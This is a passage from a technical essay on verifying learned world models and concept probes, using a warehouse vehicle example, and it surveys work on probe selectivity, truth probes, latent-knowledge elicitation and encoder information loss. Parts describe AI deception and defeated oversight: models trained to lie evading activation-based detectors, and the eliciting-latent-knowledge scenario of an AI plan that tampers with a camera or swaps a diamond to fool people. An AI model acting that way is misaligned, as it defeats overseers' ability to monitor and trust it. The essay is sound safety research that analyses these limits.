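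In these formulas, ε is how often the vehicle, under the control program that the verifier approved, is in an unsafe state that the probe classifies as safe. It is easy to use the wrong rate instead. In Nakamura and colleagues' car simulation, the learned value function wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe, which was 1.4% of the unsafe states and 0.4% of the states it classified as safe. None of these percentages is ε, because a real vehicle does not visit all states equally often.

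The choice of control program can raise this rate. Suppose a planner compares 10,000 routes and the probe wrongly passes one, a short cut through the spot where a worker is crouching. The error rate over all routes is 1 in 10,000. But if the planner picks the fastest route that the probe passes, and the short cut is the fastest, it will choose the unsafe route every time. Dalrymple and colleagues describe the general problem as Goodhart's law: a stand-in for a concept such as harm can match human judgment in normal situations but differ from it once a system optimises for the stand-in.

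One way designers can ease the budget is to use several detectors. If two detectors fail independently, each at most once in a thousand cases, both fail together at most once in a million. But two probes on the same latent state share an encoder, so they are likely to miss some of the same people. Bloomfield and Rushby note that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable, but that it is hard to show how much diversity helps in any particular case.

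The other way is to shorten the period each proof covers. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited time and verifying it again before it continues. Shorter horizons help with the latent dynamics, whose errors build up over a long prediction, but they don't reduce the number of steps at which the probe can err. An eight-hour day has 288,000 steps whether one proof covers them all or 14,400 proofs cover twenty each.

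The bound can therefore include an error rate, and for many purposes "90%, provided that ε is at most 1 in 10,000" is a better statement than an unqualified "safe". The condition on ε is still an empirical claim about the probe. To support a rate of one in a million directly, engineers would need several million labelled cases.

### A cautious probe

Designers can also make the probe err toward "unsafe" by having it report "safe" only when the score exceeds some threshold τ, rather than whenever the score is positive. Raising τ can change a verdict from "safe" to "unsafe" but never the reverse, so it can remove false-safe errors but not add them. If τ is above the score of every reachable unsafe state, the probe makes no false-safe errors and is sound.

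Nobody knows the highest score of an unsafe state. Suppose the highest score among the unsafe test examples is 0.2, and the engineers set τ to 0.5 to leave a margin. A worker in a hooded white overall, unlike anyone in the test set, might still score 0.9. The margin makes it more plausible that every unsafe state scores below 0.5, but does not prove it, because this is again a claim about cases that nobody has labelled.

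Every increase in τ also adds false alarms. Almost any filter can look safe if it refuses enough actions, so a fair comparison has to hold the safety level fixed. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* compares three ways of adding safety labels to a world model. It sets all three to the same conformal bound, a statistical limit on errors obtained from held-out examples, and measures how often each one refuses actions.

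False alarms can cause harm. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss automatic emergency braking in cars, which may brake unnecessarily and cause a rear-end collision. The warehouse vehicle could drop its load if it braked too hard, and a falling pallet would not violate the rule "never touch a person".

Emergency braking is also the best example of caution that works, and it needs no concept probe. It uses a simple sensor such as radar, with control laws that engineers derive from the physics of the vehicle. Bloomfield and Rushby think strong assurance is feasible for such a system in a narrow domain, such as forward collisions on highways below 80 miles per hour. Similarly, the warehouse engineers could forbid the vehicle to approach any solid object too fast to stop before hitting it. Every person is a solid object, so the rule would protect people without needing a definition of a person. But the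 vehicle would have to creep up to every pallet it lifts, and the rule would not protect a worker who walks into its side.

Dalrymple and colleagues include among the options for writing specifications such conservative predicates, which are sufficient for safety but not necessary. The co-author's reply to critics gives an example from biology. To rule out that a virus infects people, one could check each of its proteins against each protein on the surface of human cells and reject the virus if any pair might let it in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. The check errs on the safe side because a virus has to get into a cell before it can infect it. With a probe, there is no comparable reason why every dangerous case should fall below a higher threshold.

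### Keeping the proof within the training range

The remaining objection comes from Skalse. When Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues presented their paper on the forum LessWrong, a critic asked how anyone could define harm in terms of a world model that nobody can interpret. The critic thought this was most of the difficulty. To use the model's internal variables in a definition of harm, designers would have to solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is how to get a model to report what it internally represents.

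Skalse partly agreed. He said designers probably do face that problem if they train a black-box model to predict raw sensor data and then try to extract the variables they need, and he "would not be very optimistic about that working". The warehouse engineers' plan, a probe on a frozen world model, is close to this. Skalse suggested that designers could instead train a model to directly predict every variable in their definition of harm. The critic replied that one can always train a model to predict whether a diamond is in a vault in cases that people can label, but that the model's reliability would depend on how it generalises.

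Skalse answered that he would use the model for proofs only in situations that are "within the range of the training distribution in some sense", where learning theory can give guarantees. His example is a chess program that must not lose within n moves. Human testers could play against it and train it on the games it loses, but they might overlook a winning strategy. Alternatively, designers could train a network to model the rules of chess and use statistics to bound the fraction of positions and moves on which the network is wrong. They could then prove that, according to this model, the program cannot lose within n moves. Skalse considers this guarantee much stronger, because the rules of chess are far simpler than good play. He concedes that it is not absolute, since the model will probably contain some errors and the chess program might target them.

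The chess example supports proofs over learned models in general better than it supports probes. Anyone who knows the rules can check a chess label, and a computer can produce as many correct labels as the designers want. For "a person is in the way", every label requires human judgment or a simulator. The bound in the example is also on a fraction of cases, while the proof requires the model to be right on the particular positions the chess program reaches.

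As a further safeguard, Skalse proposes that operators compare the model's predictions with what happens and stop the program at the first contradiction. In chess, this check would immediately expose an illegal move that the model had allowed. In the warehouse, it would catch errors in the latent dynamics, because the next image gives a new latent state to compare with the predicted one. It would not catch a false-safe error, because the probe can misjudge both latent states even when they match perfectly, and operators might not see a contradiction until the collision.

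If the proof is restricted to the training range, it guarantees only that h(xₜ) ≥ 0 if every state xₜ stays within a set D of familiar situations. This claim is easier to defend, provided that the probe is sound on D, and it gives the operators a definite condition to monitor. But "familiar" has no formula in pixels either, so the engineers would probably train a second classifier to recognise unfamiliar situations, and that classifier would have its own error rate. It would be needed regularly, since Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI systems create new situations themselves.

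## Whether a probe reads the intended concept

The usual evidence that a probe is sound, at least in familiar situations, is a high score on labelled test cases. Suppose the warehouse engineers test their probe on 2,000 images, half of which show a person in the vehicle's way, and it classifies 99.7% of them correctly, but it has really learned to detect high-visibility vests. Almost everyone in the warehouse wears one, so the probe wrongly reports "safe" on only six images, all of visitors in ordinary clothes.

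The engineers might take the score as support for any of four claims:

1. The latent state contains enough information to predict the labels.
2. The probe reads the concept "person", not something that usually accompanies people.
3. The world model uses the same information in its own predictions.
4. The labels match what the owner means by "a person in the way".

The vest probe predicts nearly all the labels from the latent state, but it does not read the concept "person". Its score provides no evidence about what the world model uses or what the labels mean.

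### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a representation preserves all the information in the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it. A high score may therefore reflect what the probe learned and reveal little about how the model represents the world.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018. The probes predict each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For comparison, Hewitt and Liang created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag and using it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be tagged as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's accuracy on the part-of-speech task and its accuracy on the control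 task its selectivity.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large one could have got most of its score by memorising words.

The warehouse engineers could toss a coin for each of 400 shelf bays and give every image from a bay the same random label. If a probe learns these labels well, it can recognise bays, so the probe trained on the real labels may have learned that people usually stand at the packing bays. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) faces a similar problem because a hidden state's position in a chain of reasoning partly predicts its label. It adds a stricter control that shuffles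 the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe trained on them can learn only position. All 50 of the main probes beat this control. The warehouse engineers would shuffle the real labels among images from the same bay.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation holds nothing useful for a random task. It tested a probe that reached 74% on random tags, which made the probe look unselective, although another test had ranked it as the most selective. Doubting the assumption seems reasonable, since random tags depend on the word's identity, which language models do represent.

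For a safety proof, it also matters little whether the encoder or the probe computes the verdicts, as long as they are right. Low selectivity is still a warning that the probe may have memorised places. High selectivity is less reassuring than the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) suggests. The survey takes it to show that the representation encodes the target property, but the vest probe would easily pass both warehouse controls, because vests do not depend on the coin tosses and people wear them in every bay.

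### Truth and negation

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) describes a well-known case of probes reading a correlate of the intended concept. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes to tell true statements from false ones using the internal states of LLaMA 30b. The training statements covered subjects such as animals, cities and inventions. When tested on scientific facts, a subject not included in training, the probes were right 81% to 83% of the time, depending on the layer. This looks like evidence that they had found a general representation of truth.

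Levinstein and Herrmann then negated the test sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%, well below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the probes often responded to the claim being negated. Even after training on the original scientific facts and on 550 negated sentences about companies, the probes reached only 53% to 60% accuracy on the negated facts.

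The researchers list properties that would have fitted their original data about as well as truth, including "true and contains no negation", "true and commonly believed" and "true and easy to verify online". Better data can rule out some of these, but no labelled example can separate "true" from "true and verifiable", because people can only label sentences whose truth they can establish.

Later work has dealt with negation. *Truth is Universal* presents a classifier that distinguishes simple true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy. Another difficulty is that detection depends on what makes the model lie. In *Did You Lie?*, detectors work better on more capable models when a prompt tells the model to lie, but every detector based on internal activations does much worse when training has made the model lie.

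The same would probably happen with the vest probe. The engineers can add photos of people without vests and of vests on hooks, then retrain the probe so that it no longer depends on vests. But it may then depend on upright posture and miss a worker crouching behind a pallet. Each correction removes one correlate, usually one that somebody has already thought of.

### Whether the world model uses what the probe reads

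The verifier applies the probe to predicted latent states, so its result depends on how the latent dynamics handle information about people. Suppose the world model treats a worker at the side of the aisle like a stack of boxes and predicts that he will stay where he is. The probe correctly reads the predicted states as "safe", the verifier approves the plan, and the vehicle hits the worker when he steps out. Testing the probe on current images would not reveal the world model's error.

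*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) explains that accuracy cannot show whether a probe reads the intended concept, because many probes can be equally accurate while relying on different directions in the latent space, and the model may use none of those directions. Researchers therefore intervene by changing part of the model's internal state and checking whether the output changes.

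In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) probed and replaced internal states in an image model trained to count black shapes. The model splits an image into patches and keeps an internal state for each one. In the final layers, a probe could read the total count from a patch containing an object with over 90% accuracy. But when they replaced that patch's state with one from an image with a different count, the model's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, the probe did much worse, yet the same replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2.

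The closest evidence on latent world models comes from Tan and colleagues, who used a simulated finger that pushes objects with hidden mass, drag and stiffness. For each model, they measured how much of the variation in a property a linear probe could read from the latent state. They also measured how strongly the model's forecasts depended on that property, using a slope ratio where 1 means as strongly as in the simulator and 0 means not at all. They then gave one model extra training targets that made the properties easier to read.

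| Property | Readout, before → after | Forecast dependence, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.10 → 0.48 | 0.05 → 0.23 |
| Stiffness | 0.67 → 0.83 | 0.62 → 0.72 |
| Drag | 0.06 → 0.41 | 0.07 → 0.12 |

With the extra targets, drag became far more readable from the model's latent state but hardly affected its forecasts. When objects were gliding freely, a probe could read drag almost perfectly, yet the model predicted that objects with more drag would slide further. In a model without the extra targets, drag was much harder to read, but the predicted glides shortened with drag at almost exactly the right rate (a ratio of 1.04).

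A model can also predict well without using the variables people would choose. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planetary positions with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The search produced a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's law. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out the distance to the sun. The same search recovered Newton's law from a comparison model that had access to the true masses, positions and velocities.

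Vafa and colleagues found something similar with the board game Othello. When they trained a game-playing model to output the board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the same legal moves as the real one. The model seemed to have kept enough of the board to predict the next move. A world model trained on ordinary driving might likewise keep only as much information about a worker as it needs to predict the next few images.

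In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the planetary failure to design choices. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates, added noise during training and gave the model only the most recent positions. The model then represented Newtonian forces, but when it was given more of the past, it fitted ellipses to the orbits instead. The failure was therefore avoidable, but they could diagnose and correct it because they knew the right law, and nobody has a comparable law for warehouse workers.

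The engineers can still intervene on their own model. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) demonstrates this with a simulated robot arm by changing one number in the latent state, running the latent dynamics forward, and checking whether the predicted images change as they should. In the warehouse, the engineers could replace the part of z that the probe reads as "person" with the same part from an image of boxes. If the predicted motion stays the same, the world model is not using the difference.

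They would have to measure the right output, though. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an experiment on a language model that considers several candidate answers before choosing one. Swapping an internal state made the model mention a different candidate next in 70% of 397 cases. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the researchers changed nothing. For the vehicle, the relevant output is the predicted state at all twenty steps, not just the next one.

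### What the labels mean

Training fits a probe to its labels, which may not match the concept people intend. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives an example from language models. Researchers use truth probes, trained on statements labelled true or false, to detect deception. However, some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, and even a perfect detector of falsehoods would miss these.

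In the warehouse, a worker walks behind a pallet and crouches. The labeller sees a single image with no person in it and chooses "safe". The latent state can carry some memory of earlier images, so it may still contain the worker's position, but training on such labels teaches the probe to detect visible people and ignore the hidden worker.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment about this kind of mismatch. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the camera's video so far and a planned series of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The system then chooses a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the tampering somewhere. The designers therefore train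 a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's representation into human terms. If the predictor stores what is at each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond.
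- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The translator and the simulator give the same answer on every case that people can label correctly, so they have the same training loss on those cases. When a plan fools the camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If the labellers make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes.

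Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would produce, and they reject any strategy that fails in some conceivable case. The thought experiment therefore shows only that the labels are not enough to select between the two reporters. Training would need something more, such as a preference for one kind of reporter. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe one such proposal, which rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's state. The counterexample is a simulator that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. It picks one of the possible worlds that fit the video and answers as if that world were real, so its answers vary with the state without being translations of it.

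A safety probe is a simple reporter, too small to simulate a person's reasoning. It could still read the wrong concept, because "no person is visible" may be an easy property to read. As a practical remedy, the warehouse engineers can label images using tracking tags or a second camera that shows who was behind the pallet. Christiano and colleagues also favour extra sensors, but doubt that these would be enough against an AI system whose plans no person can follow.

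### The regress of specifications

Could a verifier prove that the probe reads "person"? It would have to prove that

l(E(c(x))) = "unsafe" exactly when P(x), for every reachable x,

where c is the camera, E the encoder and P(x) means that a person is in the way in state x. This requires P as a formula, and the engineers trained the probe because they had none. The distance function h(x) does not supply one, because it assumes that x already records which bodies are human.

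One could use a second network, g, as a reference and prove that the probe agrees with g on every image. That proof may be feasible, but someone would then have to certify that g detects people. A third network could serve as the reference for g, but it would need the same certification, and so on. A verifier could check each agreement, but agreement between networks does not show that any of them detects people.

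The engineers can stop the regress by accepting a simulator's record of where it placed its people as the definition, but the resulting proof covers only simulated people. Alternatively, they can compare the probe with human judgments on a sample of real images, which gives statistical evidence about real people but not a proof.

The engineers can prove that a probe respects some properties of the concept without fully defining the concept. A person remains a person when the colours change, so the engineers can require the probe's verdict to stay the same when a fixed rule swaps an image's colour channels. The rule is an exact formula, and a probe that depends on fluorescent yellow would fail the check. A probe that passes might still depend on the vest's reflective stripes.

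### Guaranteed extrapolation from easy cases

Perhaps a method could extend a concept from easy cases to hard ones with a guarantee, even though nobody can define the concept. In 2022, researchers responding to Christiano and colleagues argued that such a method would be suspiciously powerful. They call a case easy if people can answer it perfectly and can also recognise that it is one they can answer. The method receives labelled easy cases and a predictor's internal states, and returns a reporter that meets two requirements:

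- It never answers "yes" when the true answer is "no".
- It answers "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

If "yes" stands for "safe", the first requirement is probe soundness. The second excludes reporters that refuse to answer anything new.

The argument then applies the method repeatedly, starting from a small set of easy examples. Every new "yes" is certain to be correct, so the researchers can add these cases to the easy set and run the method again, with a new predictor if necessary. Each run yields another sound reporter, which adds more cases. If a suitable predictor always exists, the process can stop only when no cases remain, and by then the reporters together answer every question correctly.

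The researchers find this implausible because extending a concept to unfamiliar cases seems to depend on what people value. If a dog were turned into its exact mirror image, every organ would look healthy, but the dog would starve because its reversed molecules couldn't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond, by contrast, would be as good as the original. A method that treats these cases differently must draw on information about what people want from dogs and from diamonds, and the training data contained none. A method that stops before such cases must identify where to stop, which the researchers think requires the same information. They suspect that guaranteed extrapolation from a limited set of easy cases is impossible, but they found no proof.

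Critics objected to several steps. One pointed out that endless improvement need not lead to complete coverage. For example, a reporter that judges whether essays are about astrology could learn in each round to ignore one more blank space at the end of a text. Every round would add new cases, but the reporter would never learn to judge a harder essay. The researchers conceded that they might need a stronger requirement, such as having each round solve a fixed share of the remaining cases.

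Other critics objected to the assumption that each round is certain to be correct. A realistic guarantee might be 99%, and if each round builds on the previous one and errors are independent, the chance that 100 rounds are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The researchers suggested combining reporters that use different sensors to make each round more reliable. A critic replied that no two sets of sensor data are completely independent.

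The role of values was also in doubt. A reporter could answer "ambiguous" for the mirror-image dog, and a planner could avoid such situations. Many unambiguous cases are also hard for people to label. For example, the worker behind the pallet is either there or not, regardless of anyone's values.

The most useful reply for judging probes directly compares two rules, such as "never touch a person" and "never touch anyone in a vest", instead of using repeated rounds. If every labelled person wears a vest, both rules produce the same labels, so a method that relies only on the labels and latent states must return the same probe for both. Under the first rule, a sound probe must report "unsafe" for contact with a visitor in ordinary clothes, but nothing in the data supports that report. To guarantee soundness, the probe must report "unsafe" wherever any rule that fits the labels would. With no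 restriction on the possible rules, it must report "unsafe" in every unlabelled case, so the vehicle never moves.

One of the researchers objected that the same reasoning would make all statistical learning impossible, yet classifiers do learn to tell cats from dogs. But those classifiers only have to be right most of the time. Without some assumption about the concept, the method still can't guarantee that a probe is never wrong.

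A guarantee is possible with an assumption, and it need not extend without limit. Suppose the engineers know that safe latent states form a convex region, so that every point on a straight line between two safe states is also safe. If (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4) are safe, then so is every point in the triangle between them, including (1, 1), which nobody has labelled. Lines between points in the triangle never leave it, so a second round adds nothing and the method stops without any information about values. This method meets both requirements, but its guarantee depends on the region being convex, which the engineers would have to establish for real people in front of a real camera. It would also cover little in practice, because new states with hundreds of numbers would rarely fall between the labelled ones.

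## When the encoder has discarded what the predicate needs

The warehouse vehicle's encoder reduces 921,600 numbers to a few hundred, so it has to discard something. If it discards the difference between a safe situation and an unsafe one, a probe trained on the latent state cannot recover that difference, even with more labels, better labels or an assumption such as convexity.

### One verdict for a whole fiber

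A fiber is the set of all world states that the encoder maps to one latent state. The vehicle's camera faces forward, so it doesn't capture a worker leaning against the vehicle's side. Let x be the unsafe state with the worker there, and let x′ be the same scene without the worker. The camera produces the same image in both cases. If the encoder uses only that image, then E(x) = E(x′), so x and x′ lie on the same fiber.

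A probe l receives only the latent state, which is the same for x and x′, so l(E(x)) = l(E(x′)). A "safe" verdict is a false-safe error in x, and an "unsafe" verdict is a false alarm in x′. This holds for a probe of any size, trained on any number of perfect labels. A sound probe has to output "unsafe" for every scene in the fiber. Somebody could be leaning against the vehicle's side in almost any scene, so a vehicle with a sound probe would hardly ever move.

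*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* proves the same for any function of the latent state and a planned action. The result therefore covers the value function of a latent safety filter and any monitor that compares the world model's predictions with later latent states. The paper calls a fiber contaminated for an action if the action turns out safe from one state on the fiber and unsafe from another. Both states may be safe when the decision is made.

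The camera or the encoder can lose information. If two states produce the same image, every encoder will map them to the same latent state. An encoder can also merge states that look different in the images, as one did in a simulated maze where the latent state omitted a clearly visible block. Replacing the encoder can recover only the information that the encoder dropped.

In recorded data, a safe and an unsafe image rarely have identical latent states, because a neural encoder gives almost every image its own. But nearly identical states cause much the same problem. If the two states differ by at most 0.001 in each coordinate, the earlier linear probe with weights 2 and −1 gives them scores at most 0.003 apart. Larger weights would widen this gap, but they would amplify noise in the latent state just as much.

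Sensor noise creates a related problem. *From Points to Sets* (2026) shows that a certificate evaluated only at the best estimate of the state can give a "safe" result at a dangerous moment, and proposes checking every state within the range of uncertainty. Mootz and colleagues point out that a better sensor shrinks this range, but a fiber depends on the encoder and may be unbounded.

### How training can drop a visible object

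An encoder might drop something as important as a person because a world model's training objective rewards prediction, and leaving out whatever is hard to predict can make prediction easier.

Toso, LeCun and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models*, prove that an encoder can discard every unstable mode of a system and still reach the minimum training loss. Unstable modes are directions in which a small deviation grows unless a controller corrects it, such as the lean of a balanced pole. The encoders they study are trained to predict the next latent state while keeping the latent states spread out. They construct systems in which the stable part of the state evolves independently of the unstable part. An encoder that keeps only the stable part can then predict its own next output perfectly and spread its outputs as required, which minimizes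 the loss.

The proof shows that such an encoder can be optimal. An experiment by Toso and colleagues, who trained world models on images of a cart balancing a pole, gives some idea of what happens in practice. With the standard objective, a controller designed from a linear approximation of the latent dynamics failed in all ten trials. When training also required the model to infer the actions taken between two latent states, the controller succeeded in all ten. However, planners that searched over sequences of actions succeeded in at least nine of ten trials even with the standard models, so those encoders had kept a lot of information about the pole.

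In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) report a more severe loss. They trained encoders on the video game Pong, whose state (apart from velocities) consists of six numbers. The latent state had 192 numbers, more than enough to hold them. They used large probes to recover parts of the game from the latent state and measured the error on a scale where 1 is no better than always guessing the average. For a standard encoder, the error was 0.003 for the slowly changing score and 0.999 for the ball. An encoder with random, untrained weights had an error of only 0.143 for the ball, so training had removed information that was there at the start. Tuning the standard method reduced the ball error to 0.163, and a new training term that rewards the encoder for representing changes between images reduced it to 0.005.

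An encoder will not necessarily drop a worker because people are hard to predict. *Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) proves that an ideally trained encoder selects features as a set: of all the sets that fit the latent state, it keeps the one whose present values are most informative about its own next values. For example, the colour of a traffic light that changes at random helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off, so the encoder can keep the light if it also keeps the cyclist. Earlier accounts concluded that the encoder would omit the light, because its next colour is unpredictable and keeping it adds an error. Similarly, the warehouse encoder is more likely to keep a worker whose position helps to predict something else, such as which boxes will move. The selection depends on prediction and capacity, and the danger of hitting the worker has no influence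 on it.

### A failure that no latent signal reveals

An encoder that drops a safety-relevant quantity may still leave some trace of it, for instance in prediction errors. Mootz and colleagues construct a system in which there is no trace at all. Its state has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the encoder keeps only the first, so z = x₁. The state changes at these rates:

- rate of change of x₁ = u
- rate of change of x₂ = b·x₁ − a·x₂

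Here u is the controller's action, and a and b are constants. If a is negative, any deviation in x₂ grows by itself. True safety is

h(x) = (1 − x₁) − ℓ·x₂

with ℓ a positive constant, so the system becomes less safe as x₂ grows. One could think of x₁ as a machine's position and x₂ as excess heat in a part that has no thermometer.

Now let the controller do nothing (u = 0) and start the system twice from x₁ = 0. In run A, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there. In run B, it starts at 0.1. With a = −1 and ℓ = 1, x₂ in run B equals 0.1·eᵗ after t seconds, which gives these values:

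| Time | Latent state z, both runs | Prediction error, both runs | True safety h, run A | True safety h, run B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 3 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.01 |
| 5 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | −13.8 |
| 10 s | 0 | 0 | 1 | −2,202 |

The latent model "z changes at rate u" holds exactly in both runs. A natural latent safety score, 1 − z, stays at 1 throughout, even though run B becomes unsafe after 2.3 seconds and then gets worse without limit.

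Their impossibility result is that this system has no certificate, meaning no function φ satisfies φ(E(x)) ≤ h(x) for every reachable x. Any φ has one value on the whole fiber, which would have to be at or below every value of h there, but h has no lower bound on the fiber. Every fiber also contains an unsafe state, so the only sound yes-or-no probe is one that always outputs "unsafe".

The result depends on three properties of the discarded quantity:

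- It is unobservable: it never affects the latent state, even later.
- It is unstable: deviations in it grow.
- True safety falls without limit as it grows, among reachable states on one fiber.

A certificate may become possible again if any of these properties is missing. Suppose that x₂ did affect x₁, so that x₁ changed at the rate u + c·x₂. A monitor could then compute x₂ by subtracting u from the rate of change of z and dividing by c. A small c would magnify measurement errors. With c = 0.01, an error of 0.01 in the measured rate becomes an error of 1 in x₂. If a were positive, x₂ would stay within limits. Mootz and colleagues remove the third property by replacing x₂ in the safety function with tanh(x₂), which never exceeds 1. True safety is then always at least 1 − z − ℓ, so this expression is a valid but pessimistic certificate, even though x₂ is still hidden and unstable.

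As a corollary, a monitor that works only from records of the latent states and actions cannot distinguish run A from run B while the system is running. Both runs produce the same latent states and actions at every moment, so the monitor gives the same output for both, however long the records are. Skalse's safeguard, which stops the system at the first wrong prediction, is one such monitor and would never stop run B. The corollary does not cover a monitor with access to the original images or to a sensor of its own.

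The example is artificial, but Mootz and colleagues also describe a mechanical version with the cart and pole. Their encoder keeps the angle of the pole and how fast it is turning, and drops the position and speed of the cart. The safety rule requires the cart to stay on its track, within 2 metres of the centre. In this model, the pole's motion does not depend on the cart's position or speed. They simulated two runs with the same pole angle. In one, the cart started at rest in the centre. In the other, it started 1.5 metres from the centre, moving at half a metre per second. Both runs had identical latent states and prediction errors throughout, yet the carts ran off opposite ends of the track, after 9.0 and 1.8 seconds.

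A more general theorem covers linear systems, whose rates of change are weighted sums of the state and the action. A certificate carries over to the real system with a finite margin if true safety does not depend on any state direction that is both unstable and permanently hidden from the encoder. If safety does depend on such a direction, no continuous certificate exists, and changing the controller does not help as long as it acts only on latent states. The theorem needs some further conditions, mainly that the visible part of the state stays bounded.

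These results require a direction that the encoder hides completely. Trained encoders probably retain at least a little information about most things, so the impossibility result may not apply to a typical encoder. How well a monitor could use a very small amount of retained information is an open question. Still, the result shows that an accurate world model and a monitor that raises no alarm are not evidence that the encoder has kept the information safety depends on.

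### Two margins for a latent certificate

When the discarded information stays within limits, a latent certificate can still guarantee something about the real system, after two deductions. *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (Lutkus, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one of them, for errors in the latent dynamics.

The controller uses a barrier function, a score φ(z) that it keeps from falling too fast. In the world model, φ never falls faster than α times its current value, so it can approach zero but not cross it. Suppose the real rate of change of the latent state z differs from the model's by at most γ, and φ changes by at most L for each unit of change in z. Model error can then lower φ's rate of change by at most Lγ. Once φ has fallen to −Lγ/α, the barrier condition requires it to rise at a rate of at least Lγ in the model. This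 is enough to cancel the largest possible error, so the real φ never falls below −Lγ/α.

In one of their examples, a vehicle must stay at least 4.5 units away from another. Unmodelled disturbances can change the latent state at a rate of up to 1, L is 1 and α is 2, so the margin is 0.5. The controller therefore enforced a distance of 5, and in simulation the vehicle reached its goal without breaking the 4.5-unit limit. The encoder keeps the relative position of the vehicles, which is all the safety rule depends on.

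Where an encoder does lose something relevant, Lutkus and colleagues count a latent state as safe only if the encoder maps no unsafe state to it. One unsafe state then disqualifies its whole fiber. Mootz and colleagues replace this all-or-nothing rule with a second margin, which they call the fiber defect. Choose a reference state on each fiber, written x_z. The fiber defect D(z) is the furthest that true safety falls below h(x_z) at any other reachable state on the same fiber. If the designer has made sure that φ(z) ≤ h(x_z) for every fiber, then at every time t

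h(x(t)) ≥ φ(z(t)) − D(z(t)) ≥ −(Lγ/α + D̄),

where D̄ is the largest fiber defect of any reachable latent state. The proof is short. True safety at x is at least h(x_z) − D(z) by the definition of D, h(x_z) is at least φ(z), and φ(z) never falls below −Lγ/α.

The final bound is negative, so by itself it only limits how unsafe the system can become. To guarantee safety, the designer must build both margins into the barrier and check that the controller can still enforce it. Suppose φ is the vehicle's distance in centimetres to the nearest person, and the margins are 5 for model error and 60 for the fiber defect. The controller must then keep φ at 65 or more. If a fiber contains both an aisle that is clear for ten metres and the same aisle with an unseen worker right beside the vehicle, the margin grows to about ten metres and the vehicle can't do its job.

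Whether the fiber defect is finite depends on how the hidden part of the state develops. Mootz and colleagues demonstrate this with their two-variable system by varying a. They hold x₁ at 0.5, set b to 1 and ℓ to 0.5, and let x₂ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. When a is positive, x₂ moves towards 0.5/a, so it can never exceed the larger of 0.8 and 0.5/a. With x₂ = 0 as the reference state, their formulas give the following:

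| a | Upper limit of x₂ | Latent barrier φ | Fiber defect D | Guaranteed safety, φ − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2.0 |
| 0 or less | none | 0.5 | infinite | none |

The latent barrier is 0.5 in every row. More generally, the defect is finite if differences in the hidden part of the state shrink over time, the hidden part's starting values and the influences on it are bounded, and true safety does not change too steeply along a fiber. A hidden temperature that settles back towards room temperature would meet these conditions, but the position of a worker who can walk anywhere would not. The defect could still be finite for the worker, because the warehouse walls limit where they can go, but it would probably be too large to be useful.

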